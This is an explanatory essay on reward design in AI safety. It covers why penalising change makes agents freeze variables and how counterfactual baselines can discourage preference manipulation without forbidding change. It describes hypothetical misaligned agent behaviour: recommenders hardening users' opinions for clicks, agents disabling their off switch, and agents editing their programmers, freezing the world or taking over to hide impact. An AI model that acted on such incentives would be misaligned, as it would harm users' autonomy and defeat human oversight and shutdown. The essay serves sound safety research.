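# Why penalising change can make an agent freeze a variable, and how reward can discourage manipulation without forbidding change

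## The problem: a variable that may change but should not be manipulated

A system trained to earn reward can sometimes earn more by altering part of the world than by doing its task as intended. A news recommender, for example, can raise its score by predicting people's tastes better, or by shifting those tastes until they are easy to predict. Designers may want to prevent such shifting, but tastes and opinions change anyway, and often should. A system with a reason to resist every change would obstruct people who had good reasons to change their minds. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have therefore looked for rewards under which a system neither manipulates such a variable nor holds it still.

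### Reward, policies and a user with opinions

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each step the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets these elements out as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a problem. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. The agent's goal, in the formulation of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward from the starting state $s_0$:

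$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the expectation averages over everything the agent cannot foresee.

Suppose a recommender shows a user one post per visit and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The state includes everything that affects what happens next, including the user's opinions, even if the recommender can't observe them directly. To use invented figures, a user with mild opinions clicks on a balanced post with probability 0.5 and on a strident one with probability 0.3. After three strident posts, the user's opinions harden, and from then on the user clicks on strident posts with probability 0.8 and rarely on balanced ones. Over ten visits, a policy of showing only balanced posts yields 5 expected clicks. A policy of showing only strident posts yields 0.9 from the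 first three visits and 5.6 from the other seven, for a higher total of 6.5.

The reward in this example counts only clicks, but leaving out the user's opinion does not protect it, because opinions affect clicks. If the user stayed mild throughout, ten strident posts would earn only 3 expected clicks, so the strident policy is worth choosing only because it hardens the user. The recommender does not need a theory of opinion to find this policy, because trial and error over enough users will show that a run of strident posts comes before a run of clicks.

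Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analysed the same case with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, and another from the opinions to clicks. Wherever such a path leads from the agent's action through a variable to its reward, the agent may have an instrumental control incentive over that variable, meaning a reason to influence it as a means to reward. The agent has this incentive only if it can influence the variable and would benefit from doing so. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, use the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn. He would gladly control the weather, since it affects the grass, but he has no such incentive over it because his sprinkler has no effect on the weather.

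In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe a designer who cares about the means by which a recommender becomes accurate but has specified only the end, accuracy. The recommender can then improve its accuracy by making its users more predictable, which changes the task instead of solving it. Ideally the designer would assign a suitable reward to every possible strategy and side effect, but Krueger and colleagues regard this as intractable in real settings. Rewarding human approval instead of clicks does not solve the problem either, since an agent can also gain approval by altering people's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* makes the same point about a recommender that can maximise engagement by influencing the user's preferences and mood.

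Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023; 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of views on policy and current political news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not detectably change partisanship. Switching the algorithm off for people already using it had no comparable effect, apparently in part because they kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. This is good evidence that posts influence opinions, at least on one platform in one summer, but it does not show that the shift in opinions was a means to higher engagement. The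 same posts may have caused both effects without either depending on the other.

### Four things a designer might want

A designer who sees this danger may decide that the recommender should "leave the user's opinions alone". That instruction could express any of four aims:

- constancy, under which the opinion stays as it is;
- steering, under which the opinion moves to a value the designer has chosen;
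- no effect, under which the opinion goes wherever it would have gone without the agent;
- no use as a means, under which the agent may affect the opinion but does not do so for the sake of the reward that the change would bring.

A user's opinion can change without the recommender manipulating it. The user might change their mind after a conversation with a friend. The recommender might also show a post because it fits what the user was looking for, and the post happens to change the user's mind.

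| Aim | A friend changes the user's mind | A post chosen for its relevance changes the user's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Failure, and a reason for the agent to prevent the conversation | Failure |
| Steering | Success or failure, depending on the direction | Success or failure, depending on the direction |
| No effect | Acceptable | Failure |
| No use as a means | Acceptable | Acceptable |

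Steering users' opinions requires someone to specify which opinions they should have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call this an unenviable task in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They would rather the agent had no systematic incentive to manipulate preferences than an incentive to promote the right ones.

Requiring no effect avoids that judgement but forbids too much. A recommender that shows people anything worth reading will change some of their opinions. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. When it works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash does not happen, so the system has beneficially changed the outcome it predicted.

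The remaining aim is that the agent should not use the variable as a means, and researchers have made this fairly precise. Everitt and colleagues imagine giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the variable and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to the agent's reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the variable. The invented recommender has this incentive, because its expected clicks fall from 6.5 to 3 if the strident posts stay on the screen but the opinion develops as though the posts had been balanced. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this to intention: an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental to its utility (the quantity it maximises, here its total reward), which requires a causal path from the decision through the outcome to the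 utility. Any other effect the agent has on the variable is a side effect, though it can still be large. A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 post by Armstrong and Gorman, notes that even when a recommender has no incentive over the user's opinion, there is still a causal arrow from its posts to that opinion.

Keeping an opinion constant is the aim most easily confused with not manipulating it. Manipulating an opinion changes it, so a rule against change also catches manipulation. A designer can measure change by comparing the opinion before and after, but that comparison doesn't show why the opinion changed. In a simple model where only the recommender moves the opinion, a rule against change and a rule against manipulation may recommend the same behaviour. Once the opinion has other causes, the two rules can recommend different behaviour. Krueger and colleagues note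 in a footnote that having no incentive to change a person's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them. They add that having no incentive is often preferable, because nobody should want to prevent changes brought about by good arguments or evidence. Farquhar and colleagues likewise distinguish their aim from keeping a state constant and from trying not to influence it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also treats preference change as natural, but its concern is with large or rapid shifts driven mainly by the system, especially when they leave the person worse off. A limit on such shifts restricts how much influence a system has, regardless of the agent's reasons, so it would permit a small manipulation and forbid a large accidental shift.

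### Prices, pedestrians, reward functions and off switches

Opinions are the most discussed case, but the same problem arises whenever a variable can change for reasons unrelated to the agent and the agent could benefit from changing it.

A market price is supposed to respond to buyers and sellers. A trading agent rewarded for the value of its holdings could do its job by responding to the price, or it could manipulate the price. Krueger and colleagues mention an agent that drives up the price of an asset it already holds by publicly predicting that the asset will rise. An agent that kept the price fixed would be no better, because traders can't learn anything about supply and demand from a price that cannot move.

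Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, which runs beside a river, and the agent can push the person in. The designers want the agent to go the long way round. They do not want it to stop the person from moving, and if the person leaves the path for some other reason, the agent may as well take the short path.

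The variable can also be part of the agent's own machinery. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalises an idea of Chris Olah's, using the example of the source code that computes an agent's reward. An agent that maximises reward by any means has a reason to rewrite this code so that it gives more reward. But the code should still be open to change, because designers will want to correct it when they find that it rewards the wrong behaviour, and an agent that resisted the correction would create a different problem.

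An off switch is another variable that may change but that the agent should not manipulate. People want an agent to shut down when they ask, as Everitt and colleagues note, so whether someone presses the switch should depend on what people decide. An agent that earns reward only while it runs gains by disabling the switch, and an agent that gets a large reward for being shut down gains by pressing the switch itself. The first case also shows that an agent can have a reason to keep a variable fixed without any penalty on change, because the current value brings more reward.

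### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* when it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Each condition makes the other worse, because the designer cannot say what the variable should be and an agent with a reason to push it is likely to push it to a bad value. They call the rest of the state robust, and an ordinary reward is enough for it. For example, the designers of a recommender may know exactly how heavily to penalise bandwidth use but have no idea what reward to assign to a change in a user's politics.

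Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state may be subtle. Its values, such as different political views, may have no ethical ranking, or none that it would be ethical to build into a machine. Or a ranking may exist but be too vague for anyone to trust the designers to write it down. Much other research deals with vagueness directly, by learning a reward from human judgements, whereas Farquhar and colleagues try to avoid needing that reward.

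The remaining reasons apply even when the designer knows exactly what the variable should be. A reward may be unenforceable. If the variable is the physical reward function, an agent that alters it may also remove the penalty for altering it. A reward may also be illegal, as when it leads a trading agent to influence a market price deliberately, which can amount to market manipulation. Finally, designers may keep a variable out of an agent's objective because another part of a larger system depends on it, as when a second agent uses the variable to measure the first one's performance. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to judges, who may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

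The person on the path is a weaker example of subtlety than the others. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a penalty for pushing people into rivers would work in so simple a setting, and they use the case only because it is easy to follow. No such penalty is available for opinions. Leaving the variable out of the reward is not enough in any of the five cases, because the variable interacts with things the reward does include, as opinions do with clicks. Designers have to address the incentive to manipulate the variable, and even that makes the agent safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

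### Manipulation and freezing

A reward for an agent that can affect a delicate variable may go wrong in two ways. The agent may manipulate the variable, changing it because the change raises the agent's own reward. Or it may freeze the variable, acting to prevent changes, including those it did not cause.

The invented recommender has a reason both to change the user's opinions and to stop others from changing them. With a mild user, it gains 1.5 expected clicks over ten visits by hardening the user's opinions. Once they have hardened, it loses expected clicks if a friend persuades the user to return to milder opinions, because its best post then has a 0.5 chance of a click instead of 0.8. It therefore has a reason to hide the friend's messages if it can. A large enough penalty on every change of opinion would remove the gain from hardening the mild user's opinions, but the same penalty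 would apply when the friend changed the user's mind.

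## How a penalty on change makes an agent hold a variable still

A designer who wants a recommender to leave an opinion alone might pay it a bonus for every step in which the opinion keeps its starting value. Another designer might fine it for every step in which the opinion differs. These two rewards are equivalent. Write $z_0$ for the opinion at the start, $z_t$ for the opinion at step $t$, $T$ for the number of steps and $\lambda$ for the size of the bonus. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

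$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[z_t=z_0]\;=\;\lambda T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[z_t\neq z_0]$$

The left side is the total bonus. The right side is a constant, $\lambda T$, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each step with a difference. Because $\lambda T$ is the same under every policy, it doesn't affect which policy is best.

This holds only if the number of steps is fixed. If the agent can end its task early, a bonus encourages it to linger, while a fine encourages it to leave or never begin. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, trained agents on grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. They fined some agents whenever a cell left its starting state and refunded the fine if the agent restored the cell. Some levels contain "spawners", which produce living cells at random, so fines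 built up soon after a level began, which discouraged the agents from starting new levels.

The formula penalises a difference no matter who caused it, so the recommender can avoid the penalty for a friend's influence only by obstructing the friend. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an agent penalised for the distance between the present state of the world and its initial state would resist every source of change, including natural processes and the actions of others. This reason to prevent events that the agent did not cause is an interference incentive. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a clock, whose moving hands would add to the agent's penalty.

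*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) reports this behaviour in a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to walk to a goal square. With no penalty, it mostly left the sushi alone, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. With penalties on changes from the starting state in what it could reach or achieve, the agent took the sushi off the belt and scored 0.

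There are still reasons to start with such a penalty. Amodei and colleagues observe that people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to do harm than good. Wainwright and Eckersley chose to compare the world with its starting state partly because this doesn't require predicting what would otherwise have happened. However, Naiff and Goel (2023) immediately drop this comparison from their review, *Low-impact agency*, because it causes interference.

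### Ten steps with one opinion

The penalty needed to cause freezing depends on what the agent can gain and what it loses by acting. A small example with invented figures can be solved by hand.

A recommender deals with one user for ten steps. The user's opinion starts mild. In each step it has a 0.1 chance of flipping by itself, and once flipped it never flips back. The recommender earns 3 in a step that ends with the opinion mild and 5 in a step that ends with it flipped. In each step it can do one of three things:

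- serve the user, which is free;
- push the opinion, which flips it at once and costs 1;
- hold the opinion, which prevents a flip in that step and costs 1.

The designer subtracts $\lambda$ from the agent's reward for each step that ends with the opinion flipped. The agent then gets $5-\lambda$ for a flipped step and 3 for a mild one, so it gains $2-\lambda$ per step from the flip.

Take pushing first. If the agent only serves, the opinion is still mild at the end of step $t$ with probability $0.9^t$, and the expected number of mild steps is

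$$0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{10}\approx 5.86$$

A push in the first step turns all of these into flipped steps. It adds $5.86(2-\lambda)$ to the reward and subtracts 1, so pushing is worthwhile when $\lambda$ is below about 1.83. Delaying the push by one step does not help. The delay reduces the deduction for pushing by 0.1 on average, because the opinion may flip without a push, but it loses $0.9(2-\lambda)$, which is larger for every $\lambda$ below 1.83. With no penalty, pushing yields a total reward of 49 over the ten steps, and serving yields about 38.3.

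Once $\lambda$ exceeds 2, a flipped step is worth less than a mild one, and the agent may want to hold. Suppose $n$ steps remain. Serving in all of them gives $0.9+\dots+0.9^n$ expected mild steps. Holding once and then serving gives $1+0.9+\dots+0.9^{n-1}$. The difference is $1-0.9^n$, so holding pays when

$$(\lambda-2)(1-0.9^n)>1$$

With ten steps left, $1-0.9^{10}$ is about 0.651, and the agent holds if $\lambda$ is above 3.54. With one step left, the factor is 0.1, and $\lambda$ must exceed 12. A flip near the end affects few steps, so the agent holds early and stops later. The thresholds stay the same if the agent can plan several holds in a row.

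| Penalty per step | What the agent does | Chance that the opinion has flipped by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.83 | Pushes in the first step | 100% |
| 1.83 to 3.54 | Serves throughout | 65% |
| 3.54 to 12 | Holds in the early steps, then serves | From 61% down to 10% |
| Above 12 | Holds in every step | 0% |

At a penalty of 5, for instance, the agent holds for seven steps and serves for three. The opinion changes as often as it would have by itself only when the penalty is between 1.83 and 3.54. Within that range, the agent is indifferent to the opinion only at $\lambda=2$, where the penalty exactly cancels the gain from a flip. At other values in the range, it prefers one opinion to the other but would lose more than it gained by acting on that preference.

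### A narrow range that moves

The safe range is 1.71 wide, and its position depends on how much the agent gains from a flip. A penalty of 2.5 can therefore lead the same recommender to treat three users differently. It leaves the first user, described above, alone. The second user clicks equally often whatever their opinion, so the recommender gains nothing from a flip. Holding this user's opinion still becomes worthwhile at a penalty of 1.54, so the recommender freezes it for six steps. The third user is worth 4 more per step after a flip, which makes pushing worthwhile up to a penalty of 3.83, so the recommender pushes at once. No single penalty suits every user unless the agent's gains from flipping them lie within 1.71 of each other.

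The range also depends on what the agent can do and how much each action takes off its score. If pushing and holding each take off 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 1.98 and 2.15. If the recommender interacts with the user for a hundred steps, the range runs from 1.89 to 3.00. If the agent can also argue a user back to the old opinion, again taking 1 off its score, it starts doing so at a penalty of about 2.16. Reversing a flip becomes worthwhile at a much lower penalty than holding because the flip has already happened, while a hold guards against one that had only a 0.1 chance of happening.

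The penalty at which freezing starts depends on how often the variable changes naturally. If an opinion flips by itself with probability 0.01 a step, the agent does not gain from holding it still until the penalty reaches about 12.5. If the opinion never flips by itself, the agent has no natural change to prevent, and any penalty above 1.9 prevents pushing without causing freezing. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly find that comparison with the starting state works well where the agent is the only source of change. A designer who tests a large penalty in such an environment will see no harm in it, because the freezing appears only where other people and processes also cause change.

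A designer rarely knows these numbers. The gain from manipulating a user is hard to estimate before anyone has tried it, and it may grow as the agent finds better methods. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that the penalty's weight usually also has to convert units, because the measure of change and the task reward have no common scale. Turner and colleagues suggest reading the weight loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the reward may be misspecified. That is a sensible measure of caution, but in the ten-step example raising the weight out of caution leads to more freezing.

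### What very large penalties add

In the example, raising the penalty above 12 does not make the agent hold more often, but only because holding always works. If a hold failed once in 10,000 steps, and the agent could prevent the failure with a precaution that also lowers reward by 1, the precaution would be worth taking in the first step once $\lambda$ passed roughly 1,000. If a hold failed once in a million steps, that threshold would be roughly 100,000. A large enough penalty will make the agent put effort into reducing any chance of change, however small.

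Arbital's *Low impact*, a wiki article on AI alignment, describes the extreme case. Someone proposed a penalty in the form of a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes, and the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the denominator. An agent with this penalty would have spent all its effort making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even smaller. The article concludes that a penalty must not grow faster than the probability of incurring it shrinks, and that its weight must be low enough for the agent to do something besides minimise it. A designer could miss the fault in testing, because an agent might consider such remote possibilities only after becoming much more capable.

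The penalty also makes the agent worse at its task. In the ten-step example, an agent that always holds gives up a third of its reward. Turner and colleagues penalised changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, scaling the penalty so that finishing the task was worth $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, their agent never finished. In SafeLife, agents with larger penalties tended to do nothing and did not complete their goals. On levels where an agent only had to reach the exit, even fairly mild penalties left it almost unable to do so, and its safety score did not improve. An absolute prohibition is the limiting case of such a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent forbidden ever to make its starting state unreachable could not break eggs for an omelette, whatever the reward for making one.

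Most of this evidence comes from grid worlds. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers working on language-model agents have mostly looked at side effects when evaluating agents, not when training them. But *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty on these agents, in a setting where they could do favours for one team at the expense of an absent one. The penalty lowered the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting teams' success fell by the same amount. The penalty covered only harmful favours. A penalty on change in general would have given the agents reason to withhold harmless favours too.

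Even a very large penalty on change can stop protecting the user from manipulation once the user's opinion has changed naturally. After the opinion in the example flips, the agent loses $\lambda$ in every remaining step whatever it does. Suppose the opinion could then move to an extreme value at which the recommender gets a reward of 7 per step, and that pushing it there reduces the recommender's reward by 1. The penalty is the same for any opinion other than the first, so the agent pushes the opinion to the extreme however large $\lambda$ is.

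Krakovna and colleagues found a similar failure in a penalty that depends on how hard it is to return to the starting state. The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as return is impossible, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In the sushi restaurant, the moving belt made return impossible from the start, so the penalty stayed at 1 and the agent left the sushi alone, much as if there were no penalty. In another test, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal. It could push the box aside or take a shorter route that jammed the box permanently in a corner. Both options made the starting state unreachable and incurred the full penalty, so the agent took the shorter route.

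Arbital generalises the point to every physical action, since each one slightly influences everything it can reach. If a penalty counts the variables an agent affects, an agent with a detailed enough picture of the world will give all its actions the same maximum score, and the penalty will no longer influence its choice. Chaotic systems such as the weather create the same problem. Anything the agent does will rearrange the atmosphere, so it incurs no extra penalty by causing a hurricane where it wants one. A less capable agent with a coarser picture of the world would think most of its actions left most things untouched, and the penalty would seem to work. The agent could therefore pass its tests and fail later, when it understood more.

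### Stasis incentives

The agent in the ten-step example can hold only one opinion, and it pays for every hold. Arbital asks what a far more capable agent would do if told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. Its article measures impact against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent has a reason to keep the world on a predicted course instead of at its starting point. The article calls the resulting motives stasis incentives and gives three examples:

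- The agent edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had not acted.
- It spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state it would otherwise have been in.
- It sets up a system to control the weather, so that its later actions cannot disturb the weather again.

In the last example, the agent cannot avoid disturbing the weather the first time, because any action will do that. It can still reduce its future penalties, and in the article's example it does so by painting cars with microscopic machines that quietly build the control system. In all three cases, the agent intervenes on a huge scale to record less change. Arbital also suggests that an agent might influence its programmers to give it less disruptive tasks, so it has a reason to control them too.

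The article treats a frozen universe as the extreme case. An optimiser looks for the lowest penalty it can reach, even if reaching it requires something far from the modest behaviour the designers imagined. Under a naive measure of change, the penalty may be lowest when all matter in the universe is in stasis. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, this follows almost from the definition, since a world in which nothing moves has no change to penalise.

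These are thought experiments about systems of immense power, and they assume that freezing things does not itself count as a large change. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* calls the same tendency "clinginess". The agent takes precautions as far as its influence reaches, because other people's actions could add to its penalty. A commenter on that post doubts that such a penalty must lead an agent to put humans in stasis, since stasis is also a large effect and the agent might prefer to avoid undue influence over people.

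The ten-step example gives this objection some support. Suppose that each hold disturbs some other variable for that step, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$. A hold then lowers the agent's score by $1+\lambda$, while a flipped step lowers it by only $\lambda-2$, so holding is never worthwhile, whatever the penalty. But this result depends on each hold protecting only one opinion. If a single intervention holds three opinions and still disturbs only one other thing, it becomes worthwhile once the penalty reaches about 5.1. An agent that can freeze many variables by altering a few will therefore still find it worthwhile. Arbital's examples follow this pattern, such as a single weather-control system that prevents any number of later disturbances.

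### Would a smaller penalty or a tolerance band do?

In some settings, making the penalty smaller does not stop the agent from interfering. The agent in the sushi restaurant could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it moved the dish, so even a tiny penalty for change could lead it to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that performed best. Both of the penalties that had caused interference still scored 0. Likewise, if holding the variable still did not reduce the agent's reward in the ten-step example, and a flip did not increase it, the agent would hold at every penalty above zero.

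Where a safe range exists, the designer has to find it. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is too reckless. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that a designer might lower the weight a million times while the agent does nothing, then skip the safe range in the next step. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about any fixed step size. In the ten-step example, a designer who starts at 20 and lowers the penalty by 4 each time goes from 4, where the agent holds for four steps, to 0, where it pushes, and misses the range between 1.83 and 3.54.

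Smaller steps would not be enough, because the designer also has to know when to stop. In the example, the agent earns 3 a step while holding the opinion still, so it appears to be doing its job at every penalty in the table. A designer who lowers the penalty until the agent is useful will stop too soon, while the agent is still freezing the opinion. Raising the penalty from zero until the agent stops pushing the opinion would lead to the right penalty, but the designer would have to recognise manipulation, and in live use the agent would be manipulating people until the penalty was high enough.

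Armstrong and Levinstein's more serious worry is that there may be no safe range. News that a powerful system had done anything at all might change economic policy or the future of AI research. If the system can foresee this, it must either do nothing or accept a large impact. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* describes a system that may build one paperclip but should otherwise leave the future unchanged. A comment on the post raises a related problem: if people would act differently on finding the paperclip, the system might build it and then take over the world to hide it. A stronger penalty makes the takeover less likely, but it also makes the system less likely to build anything. The post's author replies that a takeover would itself count as impact, since the system could detect the difference even if nobody else could. This helps only if the penalty for a takeover is large enough to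 outweigh the paperclip.

A tolerance band would let the variable move a certain distance, or for a certain time, before any penalty applies. Amodei and colleagues mention a related idea, a limited "budget" of impact. In the ten-step example the opinion is flipped for about four steps if the agent only serves, so a designer might leave the first four flipped steps unpenalised and apply a penalty of $\lambda$ to each one after that. With a penalty of 3, which was safe without the band, the agent now serves for six steps and, if the opinion is still mild, pushes it in the seventh, when only four steps remain and a flip incurs no penalty. With a penalty of 15 the agent both freezes and manipulates the same user, holding the opinion for six steps and then pushing it in the seventh.

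The same thing happens with a band on distance. Inside the band there is no penalty, so the agent has its full original reason to manipulate. At the edge, the penalty begins and gives the agent a reason to prevent further change from any source. Widening the band allows more manipulation, while narrowing it moves back towards a penalty on every change. Natural changes also use up the allowance, so the agent has a reason to prevent them and save the allowance for its own changes.

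A measure of change may still be useful if no reward depends on it. Arbital suggests using it to show human operators a plan's largest expected effects before the agent carries it out. Lindner and colleagues similarly propose treating a high value as a sign that the designer should give feedback. This removes the penalty that the agent could avoid by freezing a variable, but people have to judge each change the measure flags.

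## Penalising only departures from what would have happened anyway

A recommender penalised for every difference from a user's original opinion has a reason to obstruct the user's friends, because their influence adds to the penalty. A designer can remove that reason by comparing the user's opinion with what it would have become without the recommender's influence. If a friend would have changed the user's mind anyway, allowing the change incurs no penalty, but preventing it does. The penalty then applies only to departures from natural change, which is the change a variable would undergo if the agent did nothing or followed a chosen default policy.

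### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues divide a penalty on change into two parts that a designer can choose separately. The baseline is the state, or course of events, against which the penalty measures change. The deviation measure turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state at the same moment, $d$ is the deviation measure and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. They compare three baselines:

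- the starting state, which is the state of the world when the agent began;
- inaction, which is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start;
- stepwise inaction, which is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, but had taken all its earlier ones.

The starting-state baseline causes the interference described above. The inaction baseline avoids it, because the friend would have persuaded the user even if the recommender had done nothing. But the inaction baseline can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own actions, including intended ones, to reduce the penalty. Suppose a user asks the recommender to explain a scientific dispute and changes their mind after reading the answer. The user would have kept the old opinion if the recommender had done nothing, so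 the penalty continues at every later step. Once the recommender has been rewarded for answering, it has a reason to persuade the user to return to the old opinion.

The stepwise baseline resets at each step. After the user has read the answer, the next comparison starts from the new opinion, so the agent is penalised for the change once and gains nothing by reversing it. This baseline causes neither interference nor offsetting. *Conservative Agency* introduced it, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it partly because it does not penalise a single action several times. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes some form of inaction as the usual reference point in research on side effects.

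### The ten-step example with a different baseline

In the ten-step example, the recommender can serve the user, push the opinion or hold it still, and it earns 2 more in each step that ends with the opinion flipped. Let the default policy be to serve in every step. Write $q_t$ for the probability that the opinion has flipped by the end of step $t$ under that default, which is $1-0.9^t$, and $p_t$ for the same probability under the policy the agent actually follows. The designer now subtracts $\lambda|p_t-q_t|$ at each step. Compared with always serving, a policy changes the agent's expected total by

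$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}\Big[2(p_t-q_t)-\lambda|p_t-q_t|\Big]-C$$

where $C$ is the expected deduction for pushes and holds, at 1 each.

Holding makes $p_t$ smaller than $q_t$, which lowers the agent's reward and incurs the penalty. The hold itself also subtracts from the agent's total, so holding is never worthwhile, however large $\lambda$ is. Pushing in the first step makes $p_t$ equal to 1 throughout. The differences $p_t-q_t$ then add up to 5.86, and the agent's total changes by $5.86(2-\lambda)-1$. This is positive only when $\lambda$ is below about 1.83, the same threshold as before. A later push gains less, and no mixture of pushing and holding does better. Above 1.83, the recommender therefore serves throughout, and the opinion flips as often as it would have anyway.

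With the starting state as the baseline, the safe range of penalties ended at 3.54. With the new baseline it has no upper limit, so the designer no longer has to estimate the agent's gain from each user precisely. A penalty of 10 is safe both for a user who is worth nothing extra after a flip and for one who is worth 4 more per step. It also works for a user who is worth 6 less per step after a flip. The recommender already has an incentive to keep that user's opinion from changing, and a penalty on change would strengthen it. The new penalty removes that incentive once $\lambda$ passes about 4.5.

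For this to work, the penalty must compare one probability with another. Suppose it instead compared each user's actual opinion with $q_t$, so that a mild opinion incurred $\lambda q_t$ and a flipped one $\lambda(1-q_t)$. Mild opinions would incur the smaller penalty in the early steps, when most users would still have been mild, and flipped opinions would incur the smaller penalty later. At a penalty of 20, the agent would hold the opinion for three steps, serve for two and push in the sixth. Lindner and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities, because in a chaotic environment any single imagined course of events will differ greatly from the actual one. They credit the idea to Armstrong and Levinstein, and in 2021 knew of no penalty that used it.

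Offsetting also appears in this example. Suppose the user asks for an explanation in the first step, and giving it earns the agent an extra 20 and flips the user's opinion. The agent can later argue the user back, which takes 1 off its score. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.16, the agent gives the explanation and then argues the user back in the second step with probability 0.81. The user would still have been mild with that probability under the default, so from then on the probabilities match and the penalty is zero. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 23, the agent refuses to explain. A large penalty therefore stops the agent from changing the user's mind, even on request, though it does not lead the agent to freeze the opinion.

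A stepwise baseline compares the opinion with what serving would have produced in the current step alone. This would remove the reason to argue the user back, but it would also deter pushing less. A push in the first step incurs an expected penalty of $0.9\lambda$ once, while the extra reward continues for ten steps. Pushing stays worthwhile until $\lambda$ reaches about 11.9, or about 18.9 if the recommender deals with the user for a hundred steps. Holding is still never worthwhile.

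### Measuring distance by what remains possible

The ten-step penalty applies to one variable that the designer has already picked out. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a deviation measure that would cover side effects nobody had listed. Theirs uses reachability, which is high when an agent could get from one state to another quickly:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma_r$ is exactly 1, the time taken does not matter and $R$ is simply the best chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability, compared with the baseline, over all $K$ states $y$ that the world can be in:

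$$d_{RR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\max\big\{0,\;R(s'_t;y)-R(s_t;y)\big\}$$

Suppose a world has 100 states, all reachable from the baseline, and 50 of them contain an intact vase. If the agent permanently breaks the vase, it can no longer reach those 50, and with $\gamma_r=1$ the penalty is 0.5. If the vase would have broken anyway, those 50 states can't be reached from the baseline either, and the penalty is 0. If the baseline were the starting state instead, the penalty would be 0.5 in both cases.

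Attainable utility, the measure from *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of other reward functions. It asks how much reward the agent could earn under each of them:

$$d_{AU}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(s'_t)-V_r(s_t)\big|$$

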